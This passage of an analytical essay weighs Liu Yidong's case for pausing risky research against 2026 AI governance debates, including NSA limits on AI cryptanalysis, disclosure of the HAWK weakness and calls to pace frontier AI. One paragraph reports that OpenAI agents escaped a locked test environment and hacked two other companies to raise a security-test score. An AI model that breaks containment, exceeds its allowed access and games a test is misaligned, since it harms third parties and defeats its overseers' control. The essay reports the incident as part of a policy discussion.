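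It is debatable whether code-breaking methods are destructive knowledge in Liu's sense, because broken encryption could wreck a financial system without killing many people directly. Still, the official response looks a lot like hard ethics. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a reprinted Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says the National Security Agency (NSA) is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, and a first look at any significant code-breaking result. It also says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the NSA's request. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less sure that all three did. He adds that the government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he likens this to a secret regulatory regime.

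A clearance would work like Liu's licence, and a first look would work like the review that his scheme lacks. But the rules would be national, and Geo News reports that it is unclear who would enforce them. Officials could classify some foreign cryptographers' work and deny them access to it. The NSA is also America's main code-breaking agency, so it may want to use the weaknesses that it tells others to keep secret. Any state that licensed weapons research would face the same temptation, which Liu does not discuss. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability* that cryptographers set up their own group in November, which at least gives the field a voice outside the government and the companies.

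The absence of publications again hinted at secret research. In October, Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, repeated an observation that a list of 376 mathematical papers from OpenAI contained no cryptography, and reports that AI companies were quietly testing whether their models could break important systems. By late November, according to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, social media users were falsely claiming that somebody had broken RSA, one of the most widely used forms of encryption.

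### Independent discovery

Two companies with similar tools found weaknesses within the same few months. Their statement does not make clear whether they found the same ones, but it suggests that a third group could also find weaknesses. If so, secrecy can only delay the spread of knowledge.

Suppose one other group has a 5 percent chance of finding a given weakness each month. The secret then has about a 74 percent chance of lasting six months. With five such groups working independently, the chance falls to about 21 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a secret that one laboratory could keep for years may last only months once several others have equally good models. The delay is worth having if defenders use it to replace the weak systems.

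The case for pausing research, as distinct from withholding its results, depends on how an adversary would get the knowledge. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. If theft is the main danger, a pause helps because it leaves no new results to steal. If Chinese researchers would find the weaknesses on their own, a pause in America mostly deprives the defenders of warning. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A source in Geo News says that the pause has set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cites estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind.

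Liu would reply that this is why the rules must be worldwide. That is consistent, but inspectors would have a much harder job than they do under nuclear controls, since a mathematical search needs only people, computers and a good model. Liu's licences also do not fit the work very well. They are for human experts, and he does not say who needs one when a model makes the discovery. Birch describes such a case, in which an Anthropic model, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a weakness in a signature scheme called HAWK.

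### The defensive case for openness

Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a weakness in a system that people are using, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. In her view, cryptography is strong because experts have spent decades attacking it in the open, and slower research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her with approval on that last point, which would be somewhat inconsistent if they had already paused.

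HAWK, a candidate for the new American standards that had survived two years of expert review, is a good example of what she means. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced a weakness in the scheme and noted that no system in everyday use was affected. According to Birch, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key for the smallest test version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme. Had Anthropic kept the weakness secret, governments and banks might have adopted HAWK, and the next person to find the flaw might not have announced it.

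Outsiders can also check a published attack. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that this is easy when an attack runs in a few hours, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Subtler results need formal proofs, and human experts still have to check that the proof addresses the right statement. With the December findings, the public has to trust two companies and the governments they have briefed.

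Anthropic's choices suggest a workable line between the two policies. On 30 November it published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main new standards. One contains an attack that, as Martin reports, would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Five days later Anthropic confirmed that it was withholding weaknesses in systems already in use. Under this approach, researchers publish findings that nobody can yet exploit and delay publishing the rest while they warn the people who can fix the problem. Software companies have handled security flaws this way for years, often with a deadline of about 90 days so that the flaws do not stay secret permanently.

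Such a line also challenges Liu's view that danger only accumulates. Nobody can unlearn the flaw in HAWK, but it is harmless now because nobody will rely on HAWK. Some danger remains after the repair, because a spy who records encrypted messages today can read them once there is a way to decrypt them. Martin notes that some of these messages could still do damage a decade from now.

The argument for openness is much weaker when the vulnerable thing cannot be replaced. Publishing the H5N1 work may have helped officials watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds, but people cannot replace their lungs the way they can replace a technical standard. A method for training much stronger AI is closer to the virus in this respect. If the team in the example published it, everyone could build the stronger model at about the same time, and defenders might have no fix to install.

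## Slowing research and changing the competition behind it

People can delay research until they have a way to repair the harm it might cause. In his 2020 paper, Liu argues that society should slow or pause high-risk frontier technology while experts disagree about the danger. He reasons that an unnecessary pause would only delay progress, while continuing when the danger is real would multiply disasters and might leave humanity unable to recover. He adds that a delay of a few decades hardly matters because humanity has a long time ahead of it.

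### The cost of delay

Delaying research by a few decades would matter a great deal to people who are ill now. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. Amodei wants AI to advance more slowly, but he also thinks it could cure most major diseases within ten years. Liu accepts that individuals and companies will not want to wait, and asks society to decide from the standpoint of humanity as a whole. But humanity includes the people who would die waiting, so the length of its future is not enough to justify the delay.

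Slowing research also delays protective knowledge, as one of Liu's own examples shows. In May 2020 Swiss scientists reported rebuilding the Covid-19 virus from synthetic DNA, and Liu cites their work as a warning of what a laboratory could release. The same method lets researchers start work on a new variant before they have a patient's sample. Covid vaccines also grew out of decades of genetic engineering, and researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year.

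A pause is justified only if it lowers the risk enough to outweigh the harm from delay. Suppose a ten-year pause delays cures that would have saved 10 million people, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the pause is justified if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 800. If the catastrophe would kill 20 million, the pause would have to cut the chance by 50 percentage points, for example from 60 percent to 10 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show that Liu's asymmetry is very strong for extinction and much weaker for disasters that humanity would survive.

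Liu compares the size of the two mistakes but says little about how far a pause would reduce the danger. A pause only postpones the risk if laboratories resume with the same defences as before, and it may increase the risk if only the careful ones stop. Amodei gives the second possibility as a reason for building AI at all, since abstaining could leave it to authoritarian powers. If he is right, bottom-line thinking does not help decide whether to pause, because pausing and continuing both have an intolerable worst case.

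The best precedent for a pause was short and had a definite task. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, one of Liu's four examples of destructive knowledge. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions that matched the danger. The accidents they feared did not happen, and by 1982 patients were using human insulin made by bacteria. The pessimists were largely wrong and the delay did little harm, as Liu's argument predicts. But Liu draws a gloomier lesson from Asilomar, citing the scholar Gao Lu, who compared it with a 2015 summit on human gene editing and found that society had become hardly any better at adapting to biotechnology.

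### Sustainable innovation

Liu does not expect a pause to be enough while companies still profit from taking risks. He wants to replace extensive innovation with "sustainable innovation", which puts safety first. In his 2015 article, Liu illustrates the problem with the example of a Chinese township paper mill that opens in a beautiful valley. Its owners get rich while the local people and the river absorb most of the pollution. He doubts the mill would be so profitable if it had to meet environmental standards. He calls the United States a township enterprise too, because it innovates quickly by spreading the risks over the whole world.

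Economists call such harms externalities, and governments usually deal with them through taxes, standards or lawsuits. Lawsuits work badly against a catastrophe, since a company that destroys a city cannot pay for the damage and human extinction would leave nobody to bring a suit. This is a good reason for Liu's rule of "risk control before innovation", under which society would develop only those technologies whose harms it can contain, however large the benefits.

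The rule needs a threshold for how severe a potential harm must be before it applies. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that misuse of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria, and nobody has managed to contain resistance since. Refusing to develop penicillin would still have been a terrible decision. The rule is more plausible for harms that could end civilisation, because later benefits cannot make up for such a mistake. Liu does not apply the rule to a particular AI system, but it would probably stop companies from training much stronger models now, because they cannot yet show that they could contain the harms.

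Liu also wants to change who gets rewarded. Scientists can win great prizes for a discovery even if its applications later cause a disaster, while people who prevent disasters earn little. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and his superiors reprimanded him over his paperwork. Liu proposes a "distribution revolution" that would pay people generously for serving human safety and society's long-term needs. Safety work would then attract talented people, who would form an interest group strong enough to stand up to the industries that profit from risk.

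Funding safety work is the most practical part of Liu's programme, because a government can do it without waiting for a treaty. It is hard to know whom to pay, however, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen, and people who make their living by warning of danger have a reason to exaggerate it. It would be easier to reward things that others can test, such as a vaccine or a reliable way to detect a dangerous AI model. Liu goes further and claims that nobody would be a billionaire if people were paid according to their contribution, but he offers no way of measuring contribution.

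Liu wants "time-limited" ethics, law and governance, with decisions made by a deadline even if experts still disagree. He faults constructive technology assessment, in which social scientists help to shape a technology while engineers design it, because there are too few trained people to cover every dangerous technology in time. He also complains that John Rawls pays no attention to deadlines in *A Theory of Justice*, a classic of political philosophy.

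A deadline is useful only if everyone knows whether research may go ahead or must stop when it passes. Whichever side that rule favours can win by stalling. Liu's general preference for caution suggests that research should stop, but he sets out no procedure. An October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is clearer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, so disagreement would keep the ban in place.

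Liu hopes that self-interest will make leaders act in time. He says they can leave the consequences of a slow crisis to their successors, while they would suffer those of a fast one themselves. The rich can move away from pollution, but money would not protect them from an engineered epidemic. This incentive is weak, however, when the yearly risk is low. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, a president with a four-year term has a 96 percent chance of leaving office before one happens.

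### The competition-mode trap

Liu uses the term "competition-mode trap" (竞争方式陷阱) for contests in which rivals are so intent on beating each other that they overlook the harm the contest does. Even the winner is hurt, sometimes more than if it had lost. His clearest examples are nuclear war and biological weapons, since an epidemic would also strike the country that started it. He also blames the trap for rising military budgets and for America's 2019 withdrawal from a treaty on medium-range missiles.

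A government can leave an arms race on its own if it recognises that the weapon would be useless even to the winner. In 1969 President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. This did not end the race, as the Soviet Union later signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its own programme.

Most contests over AI are harder to leave because winning is worth a lot. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning if they go at the same speed. A company that races alone is sure to win but creates a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each company loses 300. If both race, the chance of disaster is 20 percent. The table gives the expected result for one company.

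| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company slows | 50 | −30 |
| Company races | 70 | −10 |

Each company gains by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get −10 instead of the 50 they would get if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and explaining it to the companies does not stop them from racing. A fine of 40 for racing would stop them, because slowing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. A national government could impose such a fine on its own companies, but nobody can easily impose one on governments.

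Liu says some Western countries have not realised that the form of competition threatens them more than their rivals do. This describes an arms race in biological weapons fairly well, but it does not explain a race that continues even though everyone in it understands the danger. Controlling that kind of race requires enforcement more than greater awareness.

Liu's answer to competition is "a community with a shared future for mankind" (人类命运共同体), a phrase that has been in the preamble to the Chinese constitution since 2018. He wants countries to value cooperation over competition, safety over wealth and direction over speed, and to put human security before national security. He writes that China's peaceful rise brings new hope of this. Few people would reject the goal, but the slogan includes no method of inspection and no penalty for cheating. Since it is also Chinese foreign policy, other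 governments may suspect that they are being asked to accept Chinese leadership.

The philosopher Liu Xiaoting further supports the idea in his companion paper. He argues that major technological risks cross borders, which gives people a practical reason to think of the world as one unit. His example is nuclear weapons, which hostile powers have worked together to stop others from getting. Where countries cannot agree, he suggests that they make concessions in stages. He also rejects the hope that new technology will fix the dangers of the old, calling it a suicidal way of fighting evil with evil. That is too sweeping, given what vaccines have done. The nuclear powers did cooperate while they were still rivals, but they also kept their own weapons, so their cooperation is better evidence for limited bargains than for a change in attitude.

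### Is the fault Western?

Liu Yidong traces extensive innovation to the Western market economy that developed after the industrial revolution. He accuses Silicon Valley of making things first and asking forgiveness later. This is partly true, since American companies have led the AI race and investors have funded much of it.

The reckless paper mill in Liu's own example, however, is Chinese. In the same 2015 article, he says that all present innovation is extensive, and that both developed and developing countries keep pouring money into high technology despite the warnings. China is also one of the main competitors in AI. In 2017 its government set a goal of making it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Fudan University philosopher Wang Xingfu writes that DeepSeek's forceful entry into a field dominated by America set off global competition and made AI a key bargaining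 chip in geopolitics.

A defender of Liu Yidong could answer that China has adopted a Western model. But if every country that seeks wealth and power through science adopts that model, calling it Western identifies its origin but does little to help change it. The Soviet weapons programme is a worse problem for his argument, because it had neither shareholders nor a market. Liu Xiaoting gives a better account, in which the two main drivers of technological risk are the profit motive of capital and centralised political power, and both rest on human greed.

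In the abstract of his 2024 paper on AI, Liu Yidong still faults the Western model, writing that the surge in AI and the weak response to it show that model's defects, the fragility of human society and the weakness of academic research. He names no company, AI model or law there. He combines bottom-line thinking with "reconsideration of science and technology" (科技审度), an idea from the philosopher Liu Dachun. In *科技审度与新科技文化* ("Reconsideration and New Culture of Science and Technology"), Liu Dachun (2024) wants science to recover its links with art and the humanities. Liu Yidong takes from him a preference for balance, inclusion and decisions by consensus.

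Liu calls transforming science the fundamental solution. But the Chinese abstract includes a call to speed up building a "world science centre", a phrase that in Chinese policy usually means making China the leading scientific country. The English version omits this call. A race to become the centre of world science is hard to reconcile with his view that direction matters more than speed.

### The 2026 debate on pacing AI

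There is no evidence that Liu's work influenced the American debate of 2026, but people inside the AI companies reached a similar view of competition. On 28 July they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 names a few days later. In the text, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories warn that AI may soon speed up its own development beyond human control, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

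The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the employees want the ability to slow research and are not asking for a pause. Liu would pause disputed work now. The employees have a point, because a worldwide order to stop means little if nobody can check who has obeyed it. But building the tools to check takes time, and Liu would ask what happens if the danger arrives first.

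According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a security test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach forced the company to pause its own training. A single company can therefore stop for a while, at least after an alarming incident.

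In September Amodei called for slower AI progress so that work on risks could keep up, though he said progress would still seem fast. He then proposed legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

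A fixed wait matters more as AI research gets faster. Waiting 90 days between steps would allow only about four steps a year, even if AI systems could do the work for each in a week. This delay is much shorter than the decades Liu is willing to accept, and it would harm patients far less. But it would end after 90 days whether or not anyone had learned how to control the stronger model. Under Liu's rule, the company would have to show that it could contain the harm, however long that took. The part of Amodei's plan that would let the government block risky training is closer to Liu's rule.

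Critics have attacked both the plan and its author. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to the September essay by asking whether the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown that preserved the companies' current ranking would benefit the leader, which is a good reason to want independent regulators. The November call for legislation and outside evaluators partly addresses Karpf's concern. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the call's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Given what Liu says about responsible researchers, he would agree with Mowshowitz.

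Amodei also wants to stay ahead of China. Willison recounts that in the same week as the July statement, Amodei was warning about authoritarian governments having stronger models than America's. Liu would probably see this as an example of the competition-mode trap. But if a dictatorship would misuse the strongest AI, Americans' fear of losing is reasonable, and telling them to value cooperation will not remove that fear.

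Several Chinese scholars also want restraint. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at a different institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences from Liu's, warns against an arms race in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He argues that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone requires global cooperation. In the interview *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (roughly, "Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence"), the commentator Peng Fei asks him why people will not learn to manage superintelligence as they did earlier technologies. Zeng replies that it would not be a tool like those, and that even a small mismatch with human values could become catastrophic. His target, superintelligence, is much narrower than Liu's, so a ban would be easier to define.

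Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) want global cooperation on terms that fit AI, but they doubt the models that people use for it. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), they warn that AI works and spreads differently from nuclear technology, and that a Cold War picture of two superpowers leaves out everyone else. Their objection also applies to Liu's heavy use of nuclear examples.

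### Four conditions for correcting a great error

Liu says a society can correct a mistake on this scale only if people share a correct understanding, expect everyone to gain, and act together effectively, with the other necessary circumstances in place at the same time. He compares the present situation to a high-speed train whose passengers argue about the route while it keeps moving. On climate policy, he says, people reached a shared understanding but did not expect everyone to gain, as America's refusal to sign the Kyoto Protocol showed. (The United States did in fact sign the treaty in 1998, but never ratified it.) In 2020 he thought people had not reached even a shared understanding of technological risk.

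In April 2026, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in London and signed a joint warning about attacks that use AI. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), they expect that groups with little technical skill could have some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. But Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, warns that the apparent agreement at such conferences hides a paradox in how countries govern AI. A booklet from Fudan University for the 2026 World AI Conference, *放心与放大* (roughly, "Reassurance and Amplification"), concludes that earlier calls for regulation had no clear effect and that competition between models became fiercer.

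Mutual gain is harder to find. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, argues that both countries have a strong interest in AI safety, and proposes joint risk assessment, cooperation against malicious users and more academic exchange. These are modest steps that don't require either side to give up its position. Liu's programme would do badly on this condition, because some of the people whose consent he needs would lose by it. Billionaires would lose money, technology companies would lose markets, and Western governments would have to accept that their system is to blame.

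The July signatories say that the tools for joint action do not exist yet. Liu's last condition is too open-ended to test, because a defender can blame any failure on some missing circumstance.

His conditions also conflict with his demand for speed. He says that a great error cannot be corrected without shared understanding, and that there is no time to wait for consensus. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 suggests how to resolve this conflict. Governments agreed to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. Chemical companies expected to sell substitutes, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries later helped poor ones to pay. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The negotiators needed a bargain that made joining worthwhile, not complete scientific agreement. A short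 wait between AI models, with inspections and shared access to the benefits, could perhaps become such a bargain, but it would be much harder to win agreement to an open-ended pause.
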